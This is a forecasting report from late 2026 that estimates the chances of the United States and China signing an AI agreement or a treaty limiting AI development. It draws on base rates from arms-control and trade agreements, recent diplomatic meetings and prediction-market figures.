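| Date | Frameworks or preliminary deals awaiting a full agreement | Full agreements signed |
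|---|---|---|
| July 2025, the deadline | 2 | 0 |
| Early March 2026 | 9 | 8 |
| 13 March 2026 | 8 | 9 |

The March figures start from the trade representative's count, reported in Opportimes' *The 8 Trade Reconciliation Agreements (ART) signed by the United States*, of eight partners with full agreements (Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia, Malaysia and Taiwan). Ecuador became the ninth on 13 March, after ten months of negotiations, according to Channels Television's *US, Ecuador Sign Trade Deal Cutting Tariff Rates* (2026). Twenty months after the boast, the administration had signed at least nine agreements, a tenth of the promised number.

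Cambodia and Malaysia signed first, on 26 October 2025, 200 days after the 90-day period began. Of the four Latin American countries that announced frameworks on 13 November, El Salvador signed after 77 days, Guatemala after 78, Argentina after 84 and Ecuador after 120. Thailand announced its framework the day Cambodia and Malaysia signed, but had not signed by 17 November 2026, 387 days later, when it and the United States said they had "substantially concluded" the negotiations. Both governments still had to complete internal procedures before signing, according to Newsroom America's *US and Thailand Say Trade Talks 'Substantially Complete'* (2026).

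Most of the larger economies were slower. The EU, Japan, South Korea and India still had only frameworks in March 2026. One likely reason is that the United States had already applied the lower tariffs it had promised the EU, Japan and South Korea, so these partners had less to gain from a final text. The US tariff threat also weakened in February, when the US Supreme Court ruled that Trump had exceeded his authority by using emergency powers to impose tariffs. In November the administration announced new tariffs on 14 partners after a separate investigation, according to The News International's *Which Asian nations have reached trade agreements with Trump?* (2026).

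An announcement that the Trump administration has "a deal" may refer to a signed agreement or to a framework that is still unsigned a year later.

### What share of declared intentions ever reach signature?

The signed agreements with Moscow and Beijing, the multilateral treaties and the Council of Europe's AI convention make 26 cases. The weapons treaties on nuclear terrorism (2005), the arms trade (2013) and the prohibition of nuclear weapons (2017) also belong in the count, because searching for failures while leaving out these successes would overstate the failure rate.

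Unlike these 29, another 12 declared intentions have not led to a signature. They are the six between Washington and Moscow, the second phase of Trump's trade deal with China, and five multilateral cases (fissile material, biological weapons inspections, cloning, plastics and the pandemic agreement).

| Cases counted | Signed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 29 of 41 | 71% |
| Between Washington and Moscow | 10 of 16 | 63% |
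| Multilateral, begun since 1990 | 8 of 13 | 62% |
| The same, but only those in which China took part | 4 of 9 | 44% |
| Trump's trade frameworks and agreements, mid-March 2026 | 9 of 17 | 53% |

A reasonable range for the share of declared intentions that produce a text is 45% to 70%, with a central estimate of about 60%. This is a judgement based on incomplete lists, not a statistical confidence interval. The lists omit many promises that governments quietly dropped, which would lower the share if counted. They also omit many minor signed agreements, including several small US-Soviet ones missing from the ten, which would raise it.

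The choice of cases matters most for the multilateral treaties. Without the three added weapons treaties, the share signed falls from 62% to 50%, and from 44% to 29% among those where China took part. If governments sign the plastics and pandemic treaties, the share with China taking part would rise from 44% to 67%. Stricter or looser definitions make less difference. Counting the Baruch Plan and the successor to New START as failures would lower the overall share from 71% to 67%. The autonomous weapons mandate and the US-China memorandum on crisis communications are too recent to count as successes or failures.

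An agreement's subject probably matters more than any of these choices. Washington signed all the communication agreements covered earlier, four with Moscow and four with Beijing, though a failed hotline proposal would have left little record. Nearly all the failed agreements would have restricted governments or companies, or allowed inspections. The lower half of the range is a better starting point for an agreement of that kind between rivals.

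These shares also count agreements no matter how long they took to sign, so they are too high for a question with a deadline. Washington and Moscow eventually signed 10 of their 16 agreements, but only five of the 16 (31%) within two years.

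## Where do US-China talks on AI stand in December 2026?

The United States and China now have a formal dialogue on AI, and they have promised to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. According to the American side, their presidents also reached a spoken understanding on military AI in November 2026. The two governments have not signed an AI agreement or said they will negotiate one that limits AI development.

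### One meeting under Biden

At a summit near San Francisco in November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Fudan University in Shanghai describes this as the start of formal communication between the two countries about AI. Neither government said the talks would produce a text.

Officials met in Geneva six months later, on 14 May 2024, to discuss AI risks and global governance. They issued no joint statement. The United States said afterwards that it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, while China, in its own account, objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. There was no second meeting under Biden. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, found it remarkable that the two leading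 AI powers had then gone more than two years without an official dialogue.

Biden and Xi made the most specific commitment of those years in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts. The commitment was political and did not promise a further text. Both sides probably gave up little by making it, since neither was proposing to let a computer launch nuclear weapons.

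### Beijing, May 2026: missing from the American account

Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers new trade and investment boards, Boeing aircraft, beef and poultry, but does not mention AI. Two days after its release, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the two leaders had "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments" on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

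For the American side, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) quotes this remark and describes the planned dialogue as a significant result that had attracted little attention. In treaty law a protocol is often a binding agreement, but Bessent seems to have meant a procedure. Guo described the much broader purpose of promoting AI's development and improving its governance.

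CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* points out that the new Board of Trade appears to cover only "non-sensitive goods", which leaves out AI and advanced chips. In July, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) repeated a Reuters report that officials would hold separate AI talks before Xi's visit to Washington. Officials held those talks on 20 September, 124 days after Guo's announcement.

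### Washington, September 2026: nearly the same words

Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, led the September talks as part of a round of trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. Diplomats and security officials led the 2024 meeting in Geneva. Bessent and He are more senior and closer to their presidents, but they also have to deal with tariffs, farm purchases and rare earths.

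Bessent said afterwards that the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue and an emergency hotline for AI incidents. Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reports that he hoped to start discussing protocols that would give both governments a common understanding of the main risks, such as runaway AI agents and non-state actors. The article's Chinese word for "protocols" can also mean "agreements". Even if it means "agreements" here, Bessent was expressing one government's hope, not a joint declared intent.

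Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. Their governments set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to establish a channel for incidents, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and the list of results that China's Foreign Ministry published within a day of it.

The American and Chinese accounts differ slightly. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", as The Korea Times quotes it, while the Chinese list has "in November 2026", so a session in October would have met only the American wording. The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese list still uses "AI".

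Neither account describes how the incident channel would work. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to tell the other. These details would take up most of a written agreement, as they do in the Chernobyl notification convention.

### Shenzhen, November 2026: an understanding that only Washington has described

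The presidents met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI, and called it one of the main achievements of the trip. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of the understanding from that interview.

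The first version reads "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". The second reads "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second is much narrower because, unlike the first, it would allow a drone to choose its own targets once a commander had started the operation. The narrower version is probably closer to American policy, because in the same week American diplomats in Geneva were opposing binding rules on autonomous weapons.

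The Chinese account does not mention military AI. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI safety risks, and should ensure that AI always remains under human control. This is a general appeal by Xi, not a report of an agreement between the two leaders. In September, Xi had similarly called for "human control over AI technologies", according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026).

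VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. The omission doesn't prove that Bessent made it up or misunderstood. The White House left the AI dialogue out of its fact sheet in May, and the dialogue turned out to be real. The Chinese account of Shenzhen also omitted the trade truce, rare earths and chip controls, according to The Standard's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

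There was better evidence for the dialogue in May than there is for the Shenzhen understanding. The Chinese foreign ministry publicly confirmed the dialogue, and an American cabinet member had also spoken of AI discussions. The account of the Shenzhen understanding comes from one American official, who gave two versions of it. The 2024 nuclear statement covers far fewer decisions but is much firmer, because both governments published it.

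### The November session and the Miami summit

Bessent had said on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Chinese account of the summit does not mention a session of the dialogue.

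Taiwan's United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, reported that officials would hold the next session on 27 November and that the two teams had been working out the agenda and participants, again as part of the trade consultations. Whether they met that day is unconfirmed. A session on the 27th would have narrowly kept the promise both governments made in September. A delay into December would be short compared with those in the negotiations described earlier, but it would be the dialogue's first missed date.

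Trump and Xi are expected to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* mentions the planned meeting but no AI agreement to be signed there. In Shenzhen they agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, but the Chinese foreign ministry gave no timeline for it. The plan could include an item on AI, which would be a political commitment unless the governments signed a separate text.

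### Which clocks have started?

| Subject | Public basis | Clock on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Both governments' accounts, September 2026 | None, because they promised talks and not a text |
| **Incident channel** | **Both governments' accounts, September 2026** | **Running, 70 days** |
| Human control of nuclear weapons use | Both governments' accounts, November 2024 | None, because they promised no further text |
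| Human involvement in major military operations | Bessent's spoken account, November 2026 | None |
| Limits on AI development | No joint statement | None |

The incident channel is the only part of the talks for which this report is counting the days since declared intent. Including it is a judgement call, because the governments promised a channel rather than a document. But this report counted the similarly worded 1997 promise of a direct link between the two presidents as declared intent, so it counts this one too for consistency. Seventy days have passed since the promise, compared with the 76 days Washington and Moscow took to sign the fastest hotline agreement, in 1963.

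The channel could also start working without a signed text. Each government could name a contact point, exchange telephone numbers and agree on the rest orally. A forecast question about a signed agreement would then still resolve to no. The separate promise on military crisis communications is clearer because it specifies a document, a memorandum.

The two governments could turn the military understanding into a declared intent just by announcing that their officials will put it in writing. Settling the wording might then take a long time, because they would have to choose between Bessent's two versions and define a "major" operation. They would also have to decide whether to include any means of checking compliance. Checking would be hard because a commander's approval leaves little for the other side to observe.

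### Neither government is offering to slow down

Two days after the September summit, Trump rejected a slowdown in AI, telling reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. He said the country was at least a year ahead of China, perhaps a year and a half, and that he was "not looking to open it up". At the APEC summit in November, he called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that people have to watch. He has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reports.

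The Trump administration is tightening its restrictions on China at the same time. On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to further limit Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. In September he had said that AI companies were responsible for their own agents and could slow down whenever they liked, so he seems to think the companies should set the pace of AI development, rather than a treaty.

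Some American politicians want much stricter limits on AI. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, has called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Her call matters little for a treaty in the near term, because the president decides whether to open negotiations.

Beijing isn't proposing a slowdown either. Guo's statement in May paired promoting AI development with better governance. In September Xi said the two countries should use their respective strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other", which is probably in part a complaint about chip controls. A freeze would be unattractive to a government that is behind, since it could make the gap permanent. Pakistan objects to a ban on new fissile material for the same reason.

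The two governments also disagree about where to make rules. Guo said on 28 September that China wants the United Nations to be the central channel for governing AI, while keeping up its exchanges with the United States, according to *China wird mit den USA die wichtigen Konsensergebnisse der beiden Staatsoberhäupter umsetzen* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster CRI. The same day, Beijing called its dialogue with Washington an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). American support for a UN treaty is unlikely while Trump is president, because he dislikes global regulation. For now, direct talks are the only format both governments accept.

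### The case for a narrow deal

Several analysts think the two countries could still agree on something smaller. In *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) considers a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but thinks the countries could cooperate on the most dangerous risks. Xiao argues that they should pursue practical cooperation while competing, and cites the growing number of incidents involving advanced AI systems.

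The argument depends on choosing risks that threaten both countries and that neither can use against the other. A terrorist group with a capable model would qualify, as would an agent that escapes its developer's control. Either government could warn the other about these threats without slowing its own companies. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told CBS News that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make the relationship more durably stable. That stability now depends heavily on the two leaders getting on well.

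Military AI is a harder subject for a narrow deal. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, agrees with the idea behind the Shenzhen understanding. Without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. But Liao told VOA that there is still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or escalate a war. Negotiators would need them to decide which operations count as major.

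Even the smaller plans conflict with some of what Trump has said. Bessent wants to exchange methods for testing advanced models, but explaining how to test for a dangerous ability can reveal which abilities a developer has already found. Officials probably could not share much of this while the president refuses to "open it up". A channel that carries only warnings would avoid most of the problem.

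The steady run of meetings may also have a less hopeful explanation. Kuo Yu-jen, of Taiwan's National Sun Yat-sen University, told The Standard that Xi's goal was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". If he is right, further sessions of the AI dialogue would be weak evidence that a text is coming. A published list of reportable incidents would be much better evidence.

Trade negotiations may also delay talks on AI. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told The Straits Times that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that the two sides might want to start there to build trust. The officials who would negotiate an AI text are also handling the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027.

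## How likely is a US-China AI treaty by a given date?

The United States and China have perhaps a 40% chance of signing some text on AI by the end of 2027. The chance that they sign a treaty limiting or monitoring AI development by then is below 1%. By the start of 2030, the two figures rise to just under 60% and about 4.5%. These estimates depend on a few inputs, some of them little better than guesses, so the calculation keeps them separate to let readers change any they disagree with.

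### Three outcomes and their past cases

| Outcome | Example | Past cases to compare | Clock on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any signed text on AI | A memorandum on the incident channel, binding or not | Eight agreements on communication, four with Moscow and four with Beijing | Running, 70 days |
| Legally binding agreement on AI | The same memorandum, if the governments make it binding | The same eight | Running, 70 days |
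| Control treaty | Limits on training AI models, or inspection of data centres | Fourteen attempts by Washington and Moscow to limit weapons, tests or forces, of which they signed eight | Not started |

"Control treaty" means a treaty that controls or monitors AI development. A control treaty is also a binding agreement, and any binding agreement is also a signed text, so the chances cannot rise down the table. The memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries would count only if it dealt with AI.

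*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft control treaty, under which Washington and Beijing would lead a group of countries in capping the size of AI training runs and restricting dangerous research. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, wrote the draft, and neither government has adopted it. A promise to warn each other about AI incidents would not be a control treaty, because neither country would have to limit anything or admit inspectors.

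Neither the US nor China has declared an intent to negotiate a control treaty. Brookings describes the AI dialogue it recommends as "not a negotiation at all". Officials would compare how they identify and handle particular risks, and any resulting understandings might stop short of formal commitments.

### From past durations to a probability

The calculation uses two quantities from past cases. The first, *p*, is the share of declared intents that led to a signed agreement. The second, *F*(*x*), is the share of those agreements that governments signed within time *x* of declaring their intent. If *p* is 60% and governments signed half of the agreements within two years, a new declared intent has a 30% chance (0.6 × 0.5) of producing a signed agreement within two years.

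For a declared intent that is already some months old, the forecaster also has to allow for the time that has passed without a signature. Suppose that governments promise 80 incident channels, that they will eventually sign texts for 40 of them, and that they sign 30 of those 40 within 15 months. After 15 months, 50 channels have no signed text, and only 10 of those 50 will ever get one. The chance of a signature has dropped from 50% at the start to 20%. In general, if the clock has been running for a time *a* and a time *d* remains before the deadline, the chance is

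*p*[*F*(*a* + *d*) − *F*(*a*)] / [1 − *pF*(*a*)]

The numerator is the share of all declared intentions that become signed agreements between now and the deadline. The denominator is the share still unsigned today. Early in a negotiation, the denominator is close to 1 and makes little difference. Later it matters a lot, because failures make up a growing share of the unsigned cases.

If no clock has started, the forecaster has to consider each date on which one might start. For each date, one multiplies the chance that the governments declare their intent then, the share *p*, and *F* for the time that would be left before the deadline. Adding up the results gives

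Σ *s*<sub>*i*</sub> × *p* × *F*(*T* − *t*<sub>*i*</sub>)

where *s*<sub>*i*</sub> is the chance that talks are first declared on date *t*<sub>*i*</sub>, and *T* is the deadline.

### Using open cases without counting failures twice

The standard way to include open cases is the Kaplan-Meier estimate, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. At each signing, it takes the cases that are still unsigned and under observation, and calculates the fraction that remain unsigned afterwards. Multiplying the fractions up to a given age gives the estimated share of cases still unsigned at that age.

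For example, the count includes ten multilateral negotiations begun since 1990, excluding the three weapons treaties added in the section on failures. Governments signed four of the ten agreements after 424, 649, about 975 and 1,141 days, which leaves six tenths unsigned. They signed the next one, the cybercrime convention, on day 2,129. The plastics and pandemic talks have not yet reached that age, and nobody knows whether they will still be unsigned when they do, so they drop out of the calculation. That leaves four cases, and three quarters of them remain unsigned after the cybercrime convention is signed. Six tenths times three quarters is 45%, so an estimated 55% are signed by day 2,129. Simply dividing five signed agreements by ten cases gives 50%.

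Talks that collapsed need different treatment from talks that are still young. The calculation above continues to count the biological weapons inspection protocol and the cloning convention as unsigned cases after their talks ended. Dropping them on the day the talks ended would assume that they would otherwise have succeeded at the usual rate, whereas a collapse suggests that their chances were lower.

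A Kaplan-Meier curve made this way already includes the failures, so it should not be multiplied by *p* again. Of Washington and Moscow's 14 attempts to agree on limits, three (21%) led to a signed agreement within two years. The same figure comes from multiplying the share that were ever signed (eight of 14, or 57%) by the share of those signed within two years (three of eight, or 38%). Multiplying the curve's 21% by 57% would give 12%, which counts the six failures twice.

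### An illustration with the Miami summit

The inputs in this example are invented, apart from the trade figure. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Trump and Xi announce talks on a control treaty in Miami on 15 December 2026. Let *p* be 60%, and suppose that governments finish a fifth of their successful negotiations within about a year, as in the list of US trade agreements. The chance of a signature by the end of 2027 from that announcement is then

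10% × 60% × 20% = 1.2%

With the same announcement, the probability of a US-China AI treaty by 20 January 2029, when Trump's term ends, would be about 4.8%, because the United States signed 80% of those trade agreements within two years.

Announcements after Miami raise the probability of a treaty less, since they leave less time to negotiate. The fastest weapons agreement between Washington and Moscow took 192 days. If a control treaty takes at least that long, talks announced after 22 June 2027 can't produce a signature that year.

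### A signed text on AI, binding or not

The most likely text would set up the incident channel. Washington signed all eight communication agreements in the comparison, after about 76, 82, 180, 272, 335, 450, 641 and 663 days. But *p* should be below 100%, because failed hotline proposals leave few traces and the governments could open the channel without signing anything. If the chance that they set up the channel is 80%, and the chance that they sign something when they do is 60%, *p* is roughly 50%.

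Bureaucracy is another reason for doubt. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* lists nine American agencies and departments with some role in governing advanced AI, and finds that none is clearly responsible for evaluating models, let alone for diplomacy with China about their risks. China has a similar problem with a different structure. A dialogue that both presidents have endorsed can still fail to become a lasting process.

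The channel is 70 days old, and none of the eight agreements took less than 76 days, so *F*(*a*) is zero and the time already spent does not yet change the estimate. By the end of 2027 the channel would be 461 days old. Governments signed six of the eight agreements within that time, which gives 50% × 75%, or about 38%. By January 2029 the channel would be older than any of the eight was at signing, so the estimate reaches its maximum of 50%.

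The formula gives about a 13% chance of a treaty by the end of 2026, which is probably too high. That figure is based on only two agreements, which took 76 and 82 days, and the count for one of them (the 1998 maritime agreement) started after the governments had already agreed on the substance. The Miami summit does fall on days 79 and 80, but there have been no reports of an AI text ready for signature there, so 5% seems more reasonable.

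The governments might also sign an AI text they have not yet promised, such as one on testing methods or on the military understanding that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article on the May 2026 announcement, said the new dialogue could lead to more substantive results. If there is a 10% chance each year that the two governments declare their intent to write such a text, with the same *p* and the same eight durations, this adds less than two percentage points to the chance of a signed text by the end of 2027 and about 11 by 2030, before allowing for overlap with the channel.

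The estimates are also based on a guess that one text in three would be binding. The guess is that low because the two military memoranda of 2014 were voluntary and are more recent than the binding maritime agreement, and because officials find voluntary texts easier to approve.

| Deadline | Any signed text on AI | Legally binding agreement | Control treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | 5% | 2% | Under 0.5% |
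| 31 December 2027 | 39% | 14% | 0.7% |
| 20 January 2029 | 54% | 21% | 2.7% |
| 1 January 2030 | 57% | 23% | 4.5% |

The figures for a signed text and a binding agreement include the small chance of a control treaty. Both are slightly too high because they are calculated as if the routes were independent. A dispute that stopped work on the channel would probably stop the other texts too.

Most of the uncertainty about a signed text comes from whether the governments will choose to sign one. The channel alone would have a 60% chance of producing a signed text by the end of 2027 if *p* were 80%, and a 19% chance if *p* were 25%. The choice of past cases matters nearly as much. The US and China signed all four of their communication agreements within 461 days, but the US and the Soviet Union or Russia signed only two of theirs in that time. Using only the Chinese cases raises the estimate from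 38% to 50%, and using only the Soviet and Russian ones lowers it to 25%.

The most debatable assumption behind the estimate for a binding agreement is that one in three such texts would be binding. The estimate for the start of 2030 is 23%, but it would be 32% if half were binding and 14% if one in six were.

### A treaty that limits or monitors AI development

The hardest part of forecasting a control treaty is estimating the chance that the US and China announce talks at all. They seem never to have jointly announced negotiations on a bilateral weapons limit since they established diplomatic relations in 1979. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. About 48 years without an announcement therefore gives a chance of 1 in 50, or 2%, per year.

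The estimates in the table use 10 percentage points a year, five times as much. The two governments now have a formal AI dialogue, and their presidents have met three times in 2026. But both reject a slowdown, and a much higher figure is hard to justify on present evidence. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Shenzhen summit produced no major breakthrough, and quotes Zhu Feng of Nanjing University, who thinks summit diplomacy is unlikely to change the relationship substantively. A new Congress takes office in January 2027, and Democrats are expected to press for stricter controls on AI chips. This could make Beijing less willing to discuss limits, or give it something to bargain for.

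The table uses 50% for *p*. This is slightly below the 57% of Washington and Moscow's attempts at limits that ended in a signed agreement, because the lists of those attempts omit promises that both sides quietly dropped. For *F*, the table uses the number of days each of the eight signed agreements took: 192, 200, 372, 1,425, 1,739, 2,266, 2,579 and 3,348. With the possible starting dates spread evenly, these inputs give a 4.5% chance of a treaty by 1 January 2030. The next table changes one input at a time.

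| Change | Chance by 1 January 2030 |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5% |
| Talks announced with 5 points a year, not 10 | 2.2% |
| Talks announced with 20 points a year | 8.9% |
| *p* of 45% | 4.0% |
| *p* of 70% | 6.2% |
| Durations of the nine multilateral treaties | 4.8% |
| Durations of the 20 US trade agreements | 8% |
| Only weapons agreements without START I to copy or rely on | 0% |
| 20 points a year, *p* of 70% and trade durations together | 22% |

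The zero comes from leaving out START II, New START and the Moscow Treaty, which all relied on START I. Each of the other five took more than three years, and only about three years remain before 2030. Zero is not a believable estimate, because five cases can't rule out a faster sixth. But AI negotiators would have no earlier treaty to copy, so this row is a serious reason to think 4.5% is too high.

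Using trade agreements for comparison has the opposite effect on the estimate. The time they took to negotiate may be a fair guide to how fast American officials can produce a long binding text when both sides want one, but not to how long negotiators would need to agree on inspections.

An announcement of talks would change the forecast more than anything else short of a finished text. If Trump and Xi declared in Miami that their governments would negotiate a control treaty, the chance of a signature by the start of 2030 would rise from 4.5% to about 19% using the weapons durations, or close to 50% using the trade durations. These higher estimates assume a promise to negotiate limits, so they would not apply to a promise to "discuss" them.

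### What do forecasters expect?

Metaculus, a site that combines its users' predictions, has two long-running questions on whether the United States and China will sign a treaty that "controls or monitors AI development" and whether they will be party to one. A more recent question is about an agreement to limit the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models.

| Question | Forecast | Forecasters | Date |
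|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a treaty before 2030 | 35% | 19 | About January 2025 |
| Sign a treaty before 2030 | 26% | 26 | August 2025 |
| Be party to a treaty, 2030 | 16% | 22 | August 2025 |
| Reach an agreement to limit frontier AI before 2029 | 9% | 144 | June 2026 |

The August 2025 figures come from *Forecasting AI Futures*, a Metaculus page of AI questions. Metaculus' *US restricts compute before 2026?* lists the 9% forecast among its related questions. All four forecasts predate the September 2026 summit.

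The forecast for signing by 2030 fell by nine points in about seven months. Some of this fall should be expected, because less time remained to sign a treaty. If the monthly chance of signing had stayed the same, the forecast would have dropped from 35% to about 32% by August 2025. The remaining six points could reflect a real change of opinion, but with so few forecasters, a handful of newcomers could also have caused them.

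Metaculus forecasts for later dates also fell between the earlier forecast and August, from 59% to 40% for a signature before 2035 and from 71% to 50% for one before 2040. On the question about being party to a treaty, Metaculus users gave 19% for 2030 in July 2025, and another copy of the question from that year shows 17%. These differences are small, and few people made the forecasts.

The older forecasts need the same correction for time. Assuming a constant monthly chance, the 26% forecast from August 2025 would have fallen to about 19% by 5 December 2026. The 9% forecast from June 2026 would have fallen to about 7% for its original deadline, or risen to 11% if the deadline were extended to the start of 2030. This adjustment does not account for the summits in Washington and Shenzhen, which probably raised the chance of a text on incidents more than the chance of one on limits.

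Even after this correction, the forecasters' estimates are well above 4.5%. They may expect an AI crisis, which the history of treaties doesn't include. They may also be answering a broader question. A binding agreement to report AI incidents might count as a treaty that "monitors" AI development, in which case their estimates should be compared with the 23% estimate for a binding agreement. A multilateral treaty that both countries signed would also fit the wording of the Metaculus question. And the phrase "reach an agreement", in the question with 144 forecasters, doesn't obviously require a signature.

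If the question means strict limits, though, 26% looks too high, because setting three inputs to favourable values at once gives only 22%. A forecaster defending a higher number would have to say which of the three inputs should be higher still, and the most plausible candidate is the chance that talks begin.

Easier questions have been less useful as a test of skill. In Metaculus' conditional question *US TikTok ban or forced sale?*, 11 forecasters gave a US-China AI treaty a 1% chance. The question resolved no, as almost anyone would have predicted.

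### Other markets and the importance of the rules

In March 2026, bettors in *AI singularity props* on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, gave a 6% chance that at least the United States and China would sign an international agreement before 2027 restricting frontier AI research to reduce the risk of extinction. With less than four weeks left and no such talks announced, that chance should now be close to zero.

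Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* stands at 23% for a moratorium by the end of 2033. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. The rules require a halt above some threshold and serious enforcement, so voluntary guidelines would not be enough. However, matching national bans might qualify without a treaty, because the rules refer to an "agreement or coordinated policy". The deadline is also four years later than in the Metaculus questions.

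Some published percentages are hardly forecasts. Manifold's *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* (2026) showed a 25% chance by the end of 2027, but nobody had traded on it. The automated system that wrote the question put the chance at 7%. To meet the question's terms, the two governments would have to commit to one specific set of tests, and a vague promise to work on safety would not count. They would not have to sign a joint document, because nearly identical statements published within 24 hours of each other could be enough if cabinet-level officials or their deputies endorsed them.

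A trade question shows how much the definition of an agreement can matter. Good Judgment Open's *When will the US and China next sign or announce any agreement* (2025) opened on 30 May 2025 and counted a joint statement on tariffs or export controls as an agreement. It resolved with a date of 11 June, 12 days later. The 25 forecasters had given 51% to the correct period, which ran until 25 July. The Phase One trade deal took 410 days to reach a signature, so a forecaster who applied the wrong one of these two cases to an AI question could be off by more than a year.

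Forecasts about international AI bodies can also come true without China's participation. Metaculus' *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety* gives a 35% chance, based on 86 forecasters, of a body that at least three members of the G7 group of rich democracies join. China is not in the G7, so it would not have to take part. The reasons listed beside the forecast are still relevant to a US-China treaty: AI disasters could force governments to cooperate, while American opposition to international oversight makes an agreement less likely.

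### Would a crisis make past cases irrelevant?

Many people who work on AI risk would object to using treaties from the 1960s or 1990s as a guide. AI is advancing much faster than missiles did, and a government that feared losing control of it might agree to terms that are unthinkable today. In September 2026 the Center for American Progress, a US think tank, argued that faster AI development and recent incidents with rogue AI made talks with China urgent, and it saw signs of an opening for them.

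The most direct attempt to forecast such a change is *How long will reaching a risk awareness moment and CHARTS*. CHARTS is a proposed agreement that would regulate large AI training runs in the United States and China. A "risk awareness moment" is the point at which concern about extreme risks from AI is high enough to make extreme measures possible, though not certain. The author gave a 60% chance that policymakers would reach this point by 2026, assuming they had not already done so. They do not seem to have reached it, since Trump rejects any slowdown.

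The author first expected negotiations to take one or two years after such a moment, but then adopted another researcher's more detailed estimate of about four. If policymakers became alarmed in mid-2027, negotiations would meet a 2030 deadline if they took one or two years, but not if they took four. Overall, the author estimated at least a 40% chance that there would be enough time to put the agreement in place before it stopped being useful. That estimate assumes a fairly long wait before AI transforms the economy, so it is not the probability that the governments will sign by a particular date.

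A forecaster can account for a possible crisis and still use historical durations. Suppose the chance of a severe AI crisis is 15 percentage points a year, and that the two governments respond to half of such crises by announcing talks on a control treaty. With *p* at 60% and the trade durations, this raises the chance of a treaty by the start of 2030 from 4.5% to roughly 11%. If the two governments finished in 128 days, as the governments that wrote the Chernobyl conventions did, the chance would be about 16%.

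Within months of the Chernobyl accident, states agreed on a convention on reporting nuclear accidents, but the convention on reactor safety took until 1994. The faster pace is therefore probably too optimistic for limits on AI. An AI crisis could similarly produce a binding text on incidents within months and leave rules on training for later. Such a crisis should raise the forecast for any signed text sooner, and by more, than the forecast for a treaty that limits AI.

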